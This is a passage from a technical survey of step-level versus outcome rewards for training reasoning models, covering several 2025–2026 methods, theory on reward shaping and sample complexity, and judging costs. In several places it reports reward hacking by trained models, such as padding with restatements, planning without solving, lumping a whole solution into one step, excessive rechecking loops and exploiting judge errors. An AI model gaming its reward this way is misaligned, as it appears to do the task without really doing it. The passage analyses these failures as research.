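This kind of padding can inflate a continuation-based score. Restating a correct result leaves the chance of success unchanged, so the restatement scores as well as the step that found the result. *GRPO-VPS* avoids this by scoring each segment on how much it changes the probability of the answer, so a restatement that doesn't change the probability scores zero. A response's segment scores always add up to the final probability minus the initial one, however many segments there are.

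In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a step grader on Lightman and colleagues' labels and used it to train three Qwen models. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed almost immediately, as the models learned to describe how they would approach a problem without solving it.

One of their examples is a nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the solution. The grader gave negative scores to the steps with errors. The table shows each step's credit before the algorithm subtracts any baseline.

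| Step | Grader's score | Credit when scores are summed | Credit under the weakest-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

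In the summed column, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The grader scored the steps correctly, but training on this response still teaches the model to plan more and calculate less. Planning steps score well because they rarely contain anything that could be wrong, while step 4, which is correct, loses credit because of the errors after it.

The remedy is to judge a response by its weakest step, which is how people often use step graders to rank finished solutions. Every step up to and including the weakest gets the weakest step's score, and later steps get zero. Cheng and colleagues implement this by rescaling the scores before summing them:

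r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

When T is close to zero, only the lowest score counts. The table uses T = 1, which gives the other scores some weight too. All nine steps now have negative credit, as they would if a label reward had rejected the answer, and the largest penalty falls on step 5, the first mistake. An extra restatement can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward.

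With this rule, training on step scores alone performed as well as training on checked answers after about 30% as many training steps. The best model, which also used 10% checked answers, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. The rule did not remove every loophole. Cheng and colleagues also describe models that wrote only one step or none, and they had to adjust the baseline to prevent one of these failures.

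Relying on the minimum also makes a response's reward sensitive to a single misjudged step, which would barely change a sum. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good steps, independently, it will fail at least one step in 46% of flawless twelve-step solutions.

### Attaching rubric items to steps

Xie and colleagues' paper, first released in May 2026 and revised that November, combines step rewards with rubrics. The researchers first measured how often a single score per response is misleading. They had a judge mark every step in 1,000 responses from Qwen3-8B as correct or incorrect. In responses with the right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and half of these responses contained at least one wrong step. In responses with the wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct.

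The 49.9% probably overstates the problem. The judge is instructed to assume that all previous steps are correct, so if step 2 contains an error and steps 3 to 6 apply its result correctly, only step 2 counts as wrong, though few people would want to reward steps 3 to 6. Lightman and colleagues avoided this question by labeling steps only up to the first mistake. The judge also found no wrong step in 18 of the responses with wrong answers, so it may have missed some errors.

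The rubrics come from GPT-5, which solves each training problem several times. A program sorts the solutions by whether the answer is right, and GPT-5 then compares the two groups and writes a short list of items that separate them. An item can describe a necessary step, a pitfall or an optional bonus, such as an elegant shortcut. One of the problems is:

x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Find xy + 1/(xy).

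Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric has three items for necessary steps (multiplying to get 12, expanding the product and subtracting the 2), and the pitfall is leaving out the 2 when expanding.

During training, a judge decides whether each item applies to a response and names the step it concerns. The necessary steps share a total of 0.8 points, the pitfalls share −1 and the bonuses share +1. Here each necessary step is therefore worth 0.8/3 = 0.27. The points for the items attached to step k of rollout i add up to d_{k,i}, which the algorithm compares with the same-numbered step in the other rollouts:

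d̄_{k,i} = (d_{k,i} − μ_k) / σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation for step k. The final answer has its own term, so the advantage of a token in step k is

A = (r_i − μ)/σ + d̄_{k,i}

The reward r_i depends on the answer and, with a weight of 10%, on the format. Suppose there are four rollouts of two steps each. Two solve the problem, one forgets the 2, and one adds 3 and 4 instead of multiplying them but makes no other mistake. Ignoring the bonus, the advantages are:

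| Rollouts | Answer | GRPO, both steps | Step-wise rubric, step 1 | Step-wise rubric, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right (2) | 10 | +1.00 | +1.58 | +1.71 |
| Forgets the 2 in step 2 (1) | 12 | −1.00 | −0.42 | −2.71 |
| Uses 3 + 4 in step 1 (1) | 5 | −1.00 | −2.73 | −0.71 |

The step-wise method puts most of the penalty on the incorrect step. The correct step in each failed rollout still has a negative advantage, because the answer term applies to every token, but the penalty is smaller than under GRPO. If all four answers had been wrong, the answer term would have been zero, but the step scores could still have provided a signal.

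Comparing steps by number assumes that steps with the same number do the same work. If one rollout multiplies and expands in step 1 while another only multiplies there, the algorithm ranks the first above the second just because they divide the work differently. The judge also has to match each item to the right step. On 664 items, it agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether the item applied and 81% of the time on which step it concerned.

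### What the step-wise rubric achieved

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their private reasoning mode switched off. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| GRPO-VPS | 61.68 | 61.40 |
| DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubric, one score per response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
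| Rubric, one score per step | 72.53 | 75.81 |

The step-wise method uses DAPO's training settings, so its 14-point lead over GRPO on the smaller model isn't all due to the reward. The fairest comparison is with the response-level rubric, which uses the same items, judge and data. The step-wise method beats it by 3.57 points on the smaller model and 2.75 on the larger.

The best evidence that this gain is real is that the step-wise method still led when the comparison was repeated on the smaller model with only one kind of item. It led by 2.86 points with necessary steps alone, 4.28 with pitfalls alone, and 2.89 with bonuses alone. The lowest step-wise result (70.89) was above the highest response-level one (68.96). A much weaker judge, Qwen3-4B, also gave a good result, at 71.00.

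#### What the ablations show

Without normalization across rollouts, accuracy fell to 56.76. The model had begun to put its whole solution, sometimes thousands of tokens, under the heading "Step 1". This increased the reward per token. If a response earns 0.8 points spread evenly over four steps, each token gets 0.2, but each token gets 0.8 if the whole response is one step. Normalization removes the credit for items that every rollout satisfies, so the model no longer gains by putting them all in one step.

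Another version merged the answer and the rubric into one score and reached 72.06, only 0.47 points below the full method, so keeping the answer term separate adds little to accuracy. Xie and colleagues argue that the separation stops a model from inflating its advantage by gaming the rubric. This is too strong, because the rubric term is still part of the advantage and has the same typical size as the answer term. A step that scores well on the rubric for a bad reason therefore still becomes more likely.

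As the paper describes it, the merged version calculates one score for the whole response and gives it to the tokens of every step that has a rubric item. If so, it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within a response, yet it achieves most of the gain. The method's benefit may then come largely from leaving alone the text that no rubric item mentions, such as filler and repeated checks. A version that scored the same steps in random order would help test this.

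#### Longer solutions

For the smaller model, the gain over the response-level rubric was largest on benchmarks with longer solutions. It was 5.83 points on AIME 2025, where solutions averaged 3.6 steps, and zero on Minerva Math, where they averaged 1.6. This makes sense, since a one-step solution has no credit to divide among steps. But the larger model showed nearly the opposite pattern, gaining 0.83 points on AIME 2025 and 6.62 on Minerva Math. With only six benchmarks, the link to length could be a coincidence.

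These averages also imply coarse steps. A response of several thousand tokens with three or four headings has steps of about a thousand tokens, and each may contain many separate deductions.

#### Sound reasoning and looping

The paper reports that the share of responses with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. These percentages come from one response to each of 30 problems, and one of the response-level model's responses had to be excluded, so the counts are 10 of 29 and 14 of 30. The difference is about one standard error. Half of the increase of four responses comes from right answers rising from 12 to 14, and the other half from right answers with a wrong step falling from two to zero. Two responses are too few to support a claim about soundness.

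The looping results use 960 responses per model and are more reliable. A response counts as looping if, for example, it contains more than 20 self-correction phrases or repeats its headings. The looping rate was 48.1% with the response-level rubric and 26.5% with the step-wise rubric. Xie and colleagues interpret the loops as reward hacking through visible rechecking.

The untrained model complicates this explanation, since 56.8% of its responses met the definition of looping. But training did make rechecking much more common, raising the number of self-correction phrases per response from 0.9 to 25.4 with the response-level rubric and 14.8 with the step-wise one. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on final answers, so it's hard to tell how much of the rechecking came from the rubric and how much from reinforcement learning in general, which also made DeepSeek-R1-Zero check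 its work more often.

### Where step rewards did not help

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *GRPO-VPS* tested several kinds of step reward on two Qwen mathematics models, and the table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks. S-GRPO cuts responses short at several points and rewards the answers the model gives there.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
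|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final answer only | 41.0 | 51.2 |
| GRPO with a learned step grader | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| S-GRPO | 39.1 | 49.6 |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6 | 52.3 |

The learned step grader made almost no difference, and S-GRPO did worse than checking only the answer. *GRPO-VPS* did best, but much of its gain on the smaller model came from AMC 2023, a short competition test. On the other three benchmarks, its average gain was 0.7 points. Its responses were also 11% to 14% shorter than GRPO's, which is useful even if accuracy stays the same.

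The step signal could not replace the answer check. On one mathematics benchmark, *GRPO-VPS* scored 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with the answer check alone and 50.1% with the step signal alone. When Xie and colleagues reimplemented the method, it beat GRPO by 3.1 points on their smaller model but scored 0.25 points lower than GRPO on the larger one.

Their own method added little on programming tasks, where the answer check runs the code against tests. It scored 1.9 points higher than DAPO on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, 0.2 or less higher on two other benchmarks, and 0.7 lower on a fourth. It beat the response-level rubric on all four, so if a developer uses a rubric for code, attaching its items to steps seems better. But the tests alone provided most of the improvement over the untrained model.

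## Whether step-by-step feedback is needed in theory

Step rewards brought clear gains in some experiments and almost none in others. Final outcomes may already contain the information a model needs, and current algorithms may use it badly. Alternatively, the outcome of a long solution may carry too little information about its early steps for a model to learn them from outcomes alone. Two theoretical papers reach these opposite conclusions, and an older result about which extra rewards are safe to add helps to explain both.

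### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a short road. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the rider gains by going back and forth forever. If moving back loses an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

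Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version. Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping, and it leaves the best policy (the best way of choosing each step) unchanged if the extra reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, which for a language model is the prompt and the text so far, and s′ is the state after the next step. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 they count in full, and the potential of a finished response must be zero.

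Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways, each with three steps. A careful derivation is right 60% of the time and cites a theorem only in its first step. A showier solution is right 50% of the time and cites a theorem in every step. A developer who likes citations adds 0.2 to the reward for each citation. For comparison, the table also shows a potential equal to 0.2 times the number of theorems cited so far.

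| Extra reward | Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bonus | Careful | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Flat bonus | Showy | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Potential | Careful | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Potential | Showy | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The flat bonus gives the worse solution a higher reward. With the potential-based bonus, the last step cancels whatever reward the earlier steps added. The sum adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, so it depends only on the potential of the prompt, which is the same for all responses.

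Ng and colleagues also show that other kinds of extra reward may change the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this result depends on an assumption about how actions lead from one state to another, so such rewards aren't always harmful.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. To speed up learning, Klassen suggests using a potential close to the best achievable future reward, because each step's reward then shows immediately whether the step was a mistake. Shaping also can't fix flaws in the original reward, so if a lucky guess earned full marks before shaping, it still does afterwards.

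#### The chance of success and the change in it

*Math-Shepherd* scores each step by the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from there. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that rewarding this chance can favour the wrong policy, and that rewarding how much each step changes that chance avoids the problem.

For example, suppose approach X has an 80% chance of success whatever the model does next. With approach Y, the current model succeeds only 30% of the time, but one particular second step would make success certain. If the reward is the sum of the chances after each of the two steps, X gets 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and Y gets at most 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, so training favors X. If the reward is instead the sum of the changes in the chance, starting from 50%, X gets 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 and Y gets at most −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so training can correctly favor Y.

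In text, each step leads to exactly one next state, so rewarding the change amounts to adding a potential-based term to the final reward, and the 1999 theorem applies. *GRPO-VPS* also uses a change in probability, but it doesn't return the potential to zero at the end, and it credits each change only to its own segment, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

### Recovering step scores from totals

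The main result of Jia and colleagues is about learning from a fixed collection of past responses. Each response has H steps, each with a true score. The learner receives every score under step feedback, but only their sum, which lies between 0 and 1, under outcome feedback.

The learner can still estimate the separate scores by choosing the scoring function whose totals best fit the data. For example, if steps A and B total 0.7, A and C total 0.5, and B and C total 0.4, then A is worth 0.4, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the estimates.

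This works only if the data cover what the new policy will do. To measure coverage, Jia and colleagues take each pair of a state and a next step and divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency in the data. They call the largest of these ratios C. If the new policy takes some step in 20% of its responses and that step appears in 2% of the responses in the data, C is at least 10.

Covering each step is much easier than covering whole responses. Suppose each response has 20 steps with two options at each, past responses were generated by picking an option at random each time, and the new policy always takes the first. If the state records only the step number, C is 2. But the new policy's complete sequence appears in only about one in a million past responses.

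The theorem bounds the error in the estimated average reward of a new policy:

error ≲ H^(3/2) √(C log(N/δ) / n)

where n is the number of past responses, N is the number of candidate scoring functions, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and ≲ hides a constant factor. For a fixed error, the data requirement grows with H³ × C. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight if C stays the same. That is expensive, but far better than a requirement that doubles with every added step.

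#### Why errors cannot hide in the total

Errors in the estimated step scores might cancel out. If the learner rates one step 0.3 too high and the next 0.3 too low, the total is right, but the estimate is wrong for a policy that follows the first step with a different second step.

The proof shows that large errors of this kind would appear in the totals. When many responses pass through the same state, what happens next doesn't depend on how they got there, so the data combine different beginnings with different endings. If the scoring error varied from one beginning to another, the endings couldn't cancel it every time, and some totals would be visibly wrong. So at every common state, the errors before and after it must be nearly constant across responses. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often.

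The learner may still get individual scores wrong by moving credit between neighbouring steps. This is harmless because the shifts cancel in every complete response, as they do in potential-based shaping.

#### How much step feedback could still save

The result rules out an exponential advantage for step feedback under these conditions, but not a smaller one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that if no step in a chain is redundant, step feedback reduces the number of labelled examples needed to train a grader by a factor of about n/ln n for n steps. That factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. In a related supervised problem, where the learner copies examples instead of receiving scores, *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that showing the full reasoning can stop the number of examples needed from depending on the reasoning's length.

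Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that collects its own data. They found that outcome feedback is again almost as good as step feedback when a similar coverage condition holds. But they also constructed a family of two-step problems, with d parameters in the reward function, where a learner needs roughly d² attempts with step feedback and a number that grows exponentially with d with outcome feedback. The difficulty comes from the complexity of the reward, since the problems have only two steps.

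### How an early error fades from the outcome

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) treats a reasoning chain like a production line inspected only at the end, and asks how many final results an inspector needs to tell whether an early stage was working properly.

Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. Ten steps later, a solution that was on track has a 67% chance of being on track, compared with 33% for one that was off track. After 40 steps, the figures are 50.7% and 49.3%. The outcome then depends so little on the early step that a learner needs a great many outcomes to detect the difference.

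In Emadi's general version, Δ² measures how different the states are immediately after a good and a bad version of the step. A value of 0.1 could mean being on track 66% of the time instead of 50%. Each later step preserves at most a share η of this difference (0.81 in the example above). If m steps remain before the outcome, the number of outcomes needed is at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^m Δ²)

where ε is the acceptable sum of the two error rates, for false alarms and missed errors. The table uses Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 for the first step of a 100-step solution.

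| Correctness labels before the final answer | Steps to the next label | Outcomes needed, η = 0.9 | Outcomes needed, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 305,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| One, at the midpoint | 50 | 1,570 | 450 million |
| Four, every 20 steps | 20 | 67 | 10,200 |
| Nine, every 10 steps | 10 | 23 | 287 |

Solving the formula for distance gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which a given number of outcomes could still be enough. With a million outcomes, the critical horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 steps if it is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps, even when η is 0.9.

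These values of η are illustrative. Emadi tested the decay formula on artificial chains built with a known η and did not measure η for a language model. η also changes during training. If the chance of switching falls from 5% to 1%, η rises from 0.81 to 0.96, and a million outcomes can reach back about 285 steps instead of 55. A more reliable model can therefore learn about earlier steps from the same kind of feedback.

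#### Labels at every k-th step

An intermediate label shortens the distance, because an early step's effect has to be detectable only in the next label. With a label at every k-th step, k replaces m in the formula. In the table, the first label reduces the requirement by a factor of nearly 200 when η is 0.9, while going from four labels to nine reduces it by a factor of three.

Emadi proves that spacing labels evenly is best when every step loses the same share of the signal. When the losses differ, labels should be closer together where the signal fades fastest. The number of labels must grow almost in proportion to the length of the solution, or the data requirement grows exponentially.

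A step's label must show whether the argument is correct up to that point. Xie and colleagues told their judge to assume that all previous steps were correct when marking a step. Such a label shows whether that step contains an error, but not whether earlier steps do, so every step would need its own label.

### Why the two results don't contradict each other

Emadi attributes the disagreement to coverage, arguing that the coverage ratio grows exponentially in long chains where any step may fail. This is true if the state is the full text, because two different beginnings then never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering every step is then as hard as covering every whole response. Their theorem still holds, but C may be extremely large.

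Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because Emadi's states describe the meaning of a partial solution. One of the paper's examples has three states: on track, minor error and fatal error. Each leads to each of the others at least 10% of the time, so every state makes up at least a tenth of the data at every later step. No new policy can visit a state more than ten times as often as it appears in the data, however long the solution is.

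The information the learner uses matters more. In the example with a 5% chance of switching, a learner that looks only at final outcomes needs about 37,000 of them to judge a step 40 steps from the end, according to the formula (again with Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1). A learner that could also recognise "on track" and "off track" states along the way would see that on-track solutions end well and that each on-track state usually leads to another. A few hundred responses would be plenty to establish each of these links, which together show that the early step helps. Jia and colleagues' learner can combine evidence in this way if it can tell which partial solutions are equivalent.

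The results also measure success differently. Emadi asks whether a learner can identify a bad step, while Jia and colleagues ask how much reward the learner loses. In the 40-step example, being on track at the early step raises the chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points, so a learner that never notices this effect loses little on that step. But the effect of an error doesn't always fade. If no later step can repair a fatal error and each step has a 1% chance of introducing one, a sound solution with 50 steps left succeeds 61% of the time and a broken one never does, so a modest number of outcomes is enough to tell them apart. If the chance is 10% per step, the sound solution succeeds only 0.5% of the time, and the difficulty is that successes are rare.

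The two papers mean different things by step feedback. For Jia and colleagues, it is each step's share of the total reward. If only the final answer earns reward, every earlier step scores zero, and revealing those zeros adds no information. Emadi means a label for whether a step is valid, which is new information from a person or a checker.

#### Eight or sixteen rollouts

Emadi's analysis is closer to how GRPO works. GRPO compares final rewards within a group, without computing step scores or matching equivalent partial solutions. With Δ² = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.9, eight outcomes are too few to judge even the last step, and sixteen are enough to judge steps at most six back. A large difference (Δ² = 1) could be detected 21 steps back with eight outcomes and 28 with sixteen. These figures are optimistic because only some of the rollouts will contain the step being judged.

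Emadi argues that the actual number is even smaller, because rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. On grade-school mathematics problems, sixteen rollouts were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. But this correlation probably arises mostly because some problems are easier than others. Once the prompt is fixed, separately sampled rollouts are independent. The shared difficulty matters for estimating average accuracy across problems, but GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean.

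A model can also learn across many groups. A habit such as checking the length of an input can appear in thousands of prompts, and the updates accumulate. If it appeared in 1% of the roughly 5.3 million responses used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reach at η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1 would be about 80 steps. The formula therefore gives a much shorter reach for steps that matter in only one problem than for general habits.

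A separate network that predicts the final reward, as in PPO, could in principle do what Jia and colleagues describe by learning which partial solutions are equivalent. Emadi cites earlier work in which such networks made nearly the same prediction for all early steps, and interprets this as the best possible response to outcomes that carry almost no information. The networks could instead have failed to recognise equivalent states, in which case a better algorithm might help.

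### Judges, loopholes and lucky answers

Both analyses assume that the feedback has no systematic errors. Emadi allows for random errors in the labels, which weaken the signal by a fixed factor. If a checker wrongly reports "on track" or "off track" 10% of the time, the factor is 0.64, about the same loss as four extra steps at η = 0.9. Neither theory covers a judge whose errors depend on the wording of a response, and more labels from such a judge could give the model more chances to exploit it.

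The criteria can be wrong even when a checker applies them correctly. Emadi scored 50 grade-school math solutions with a program that checked whether the numbers in each step were consistent. Six solutions with wrong final answers got perfect scores for every step, because the program couldn't detect a misunderstood question or a wrongly copied result.

Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning cause a different problem. In Jia and colleagues' theorem, the best policy is the one with the highest total reward, so if only the answer counts, a reliable shortcut is as good as a proof. Emadi's model can treat lucky answers as noise in the outcome, but it doesn't cover cases where a shortcut succeeds more often than sound reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three conditions under which training on outcomes must also teach a model which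 steps are correct. The conditions are that the model can't predict the outcome before reasoning, that training makes its predictions accurate, and that the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. Yes/no verdicts on whether code is vulnerable fail the last condition, because a wrong explanation so often comes with the right verdict.

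## What each design costs to build and run

A program can check a label with almost no compute once someone has supplied the right answer. The other designs need more reference material, and most also need a judge to read every rollout.

| Reward | Reference data | One-off preparation | Judge calls per rollout | Delay in training | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Right answer or software tests | Answer checker | 0 | Almost none, unless tests run slowly | New problems as old ones become too easy |
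| Taxonomy | Right label and a tree of labels | Scoring rule and list of acceptable alternatives | 0 | Almost none | Corrections to labels and tree |
| Reasoning | Reference explanation | Grading instructions and a hand check of the judge | 1 | Depends on the judge and the length of responses | Fresh hand checks as responses change |
| Specification | Reference explanation or worked solutions | Criteria for every problem, and checks on them | 1, or 1 per criterion | Over half of each training step in two systems | Fresh hand checks, and criteria for new faults |
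| Step | Answers, human step labels or criteria | Step format, plus a trained grader or criteria | 0 to about 20 | Seconds to many hours per run | Retrained grader or new criteria |

### A budget for the vulnerability experiment

Li and colleagues had 15,594 training functions. If we assume eight rollouts per function, one pass through the data produces 124,752 rollouts, and a reasoning reward needs one judge call per rollout. A specification reward needs the same calls plus one per function to write its checklist, which adds 12.5%. The checklists are written only once, so over five passes they add 2.5%.

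Calls vary in length, so the number of tokens is a better guide to cost than the number of calls. The judge in this experiment reads its instructions, the response and the reference material, but not the function. The checklist writer reads the reference material plus the function and its surrounding code, which average about 2,000 tokens. The main uncertainty is the length of the response. The judge's instructions describe it as the full analysis with its reasoning, which could mean a short explanation or thousands of tokens of private reasoning.

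The table covers both cases. It assumes 1,000 tokens of judge instructions, 500 of reference material, and a response of either 500 or 4,500 tokens. The checklist writer reads 3,000 tokens in total. Every call also produces 1,000 tokens, mostly the judge's thinking, since Li and colleagues set the judge to high reasoning effort. The assumed prices are round figures of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and the costs scale with them.

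| Task | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one pass, short explanations | 124,752 | 250 million | 125 million | $75 |
| Judge one pass, full reasoning | 124,752 | 749 million | 125 million | $125 |
| Write the checklists once | 15,594 | 47 million | 16 million | $11 |

Writing the checklists adds 19% to the input tokens of one pass if the responses are short and 6% if they are long. If a 200-token checklist then replaces the 500-token reference in every judge call, the judge's input falls by 37 million tokens per pass, which offsets most of the 47 million input tokens used to write the checklists.

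With short explanations, the judge's thinking accounts for two-thirds of the cost. A developer could turn it off, at some risk to accuracy.

The GRPO training stage took about 384 GPU-hours, or two days on eight A100s. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $768, roughly ten times the cost of judging one pass with short explanations. Judging would cost about as much as training if token prices were ten times higher, as they might be with a leading commercial model as the judge.

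These estimates seem reasonable compared with an actual bill. *Autorubric* (2026) reports paying about $12 to judge 50 training steps with a Gemini model. That covered five passes through roughly 320 prompts, or about 0.75 cents per prompt per pass. At that rate, one pass through 15,594 functions would cost $116, although the responses and the number of rollouts may differ. The rubric score peaked in the third pass and then fell, so the last two passes cost money without improving it.

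A realistic budget also includes failed runs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to train models to reason in Cantonese, used 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning in its successful runs and 2,472 including failed ones. A reward that often makes training collapse can therefore cost more overall than one with higher judging costs.

### How long training waits for grades

Even an inexpensive judge can slow training, because GRPO needs every score in a group before it can compute the advantages. Program checks are usually too fast to matter. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing rewards took about 11 seconds (0.003 hours) in total over 150 steps. Code is an exception, because the grader has to run it. *RollPacker* (2025), a system for speeding up this kind of training, found that slow tests could stretch the reward stage to nearly 22% of training time.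 Many of those tests ran until the time limit, and the code being tested earned no reward.

Grading with rubrics can take much longer. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) used 64 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and an average of 11.5 criteria, with a separate call for each criterion. Those 5,888 calls took 60 of the roughly 115 seconds in each step. The share was larger in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), where the judge took 1,451 seconds of a typical 2,274-second step, or 64%, when training on medical tasks.

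Both systems repeat the response in every call. In the medical runs, the judge received about 30 requests per rollout and processed roughly 43,000 tokens to grade it. The delay was partly due to the researchers allowing only eight requests at a time. A higher limit might have shortened the wait considerably without changing the number of tokens used.

The judge takes a smaller share of training time when rollouts are long. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generating rollouts took more than 95% of training time once the maximum response length reached 32,000 tokens. With rollouts that long, a judge that reads only the final explanation may add little delay.

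Developers can also overlap grading with generation by grading each response as soon as the model finishes it. In the example with 60 seconds of grading, 40 of generation and 15 of updating, perfect overlap would cut the step from 115 seconds to 75. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, used this method to reduce the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. Running the judge on the same processors as the model being trained also helps. *RollPacker* does this because it found that a processor reserved for a seven-billion-parameter judge was only about 23% busy.

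### One call or two hundred

Step rewards can multiply the number of judge calls. Mang and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro would need about 200 calls per problem to score every step of ten solutions with 20 steps each, but only one call to write a rubric. At 20 calls per rollout, one pass through the vulnerability data would take about 2.5 million calls. Each call would also have to include the earlier steps for context, so with 20 steps of equal length, the judge would read the equivalent of 10.5 full responses to grade one.

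The comparison overstates how much computation rubrics save. The single call leaves out Gemini's scoring of the small grader's training data. A judge can also mark every step of a solution in one call, as in Xie and colleagues' step-wise rubric method, and this would reduce the 200 calls to ten.

Some step rewards need no judge. *GRPO-VPS* uses the probability the model assigns to the right answer. *PAIR* (2026), a method for agents that work over many turns, trains two small classifiers to score each turn from activations the model has already computed. It estimates that producing 20,000 scores takes a few seconds with the classifiers and about 2.8 hours with a language-model judge. Generating alternative continuations from every turn, the approach closest to *Math-Shepherd*, would take tens to more than a hundred GPU-hours.

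### Cheaper judging

A program can often determine part of the reward before the judge runs. In mathematics, a developer can send the judge only the responses with the right final answer and give the rest zero. This saves the most judging on hard problems, but sound work that ends in a wrong answer gets no partial credit.

On the vulnerability task, some responses can skip the judge without changing the reward. Every response must end with a fixed marker for "vulnerable" or "safe". Under the reasoning reward, "safe" always earns −1 on a vulnerable function and +1 on a patched one, so only reports of a flaw need a judge. In the sample of 400 responses to vulnerable functions, 138 reported a flaw. If the rate is similar on patched functions, the judge has to read about 43,000 rollouts per pass instead of 124,752. The saving shrinks if training makes the model report more flaws. It is also smaller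 with a specification reward, because the judge must also read "safe" responses to patched functions to give extra credit for explaining the safeguard.

Smaller open judges are another option. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-20B was almost as accurate as the 120-billion-parameter version, but they chose the larger model partly because the smaller one often repeated itself. GPT-OSS-20B still worked well as the judge for the step-wise rubrics, and replacing it there with a four-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, a smaller judge cut grading from 60 to 18 seconds per step with only a slight loss in the final score.

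A trained grader can be smaller still. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a response and one criterion, and trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal state. The classifier's average F1 over the two verdicts was 0.835, compared with 0.443 when the same model wrote out its verdict. Used as the reward for training another model, the classifier raised that model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long, but it was a weak baseline, with an F1 of 0.609.

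Developers can also have the judge check fewer criteria. Yazdani and colleagues treat criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. A small network estimates both properties from each criterion's text. After each verdict, the system picks the criterion that should be most informative about the current rollouts. Judging only half the criteria shortened training steps by 24% in medicine and 29% in science, and the final score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO, which used every criterion. But their full method, which also judges every criterion, scored 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO, so halving the criteria seems to lose most of that gain.

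Putting several criteria in one request saves tokens because the judge reads the responses only once. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares pairs of responses on each criterion. Combining the criteria reduced the judge's token use from 2.00 to 0.52 billion and lowered the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 62.2. Grading each response separately used only 0.07 billion tokens, but the best such method scored 57.4.

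### The cost of human work

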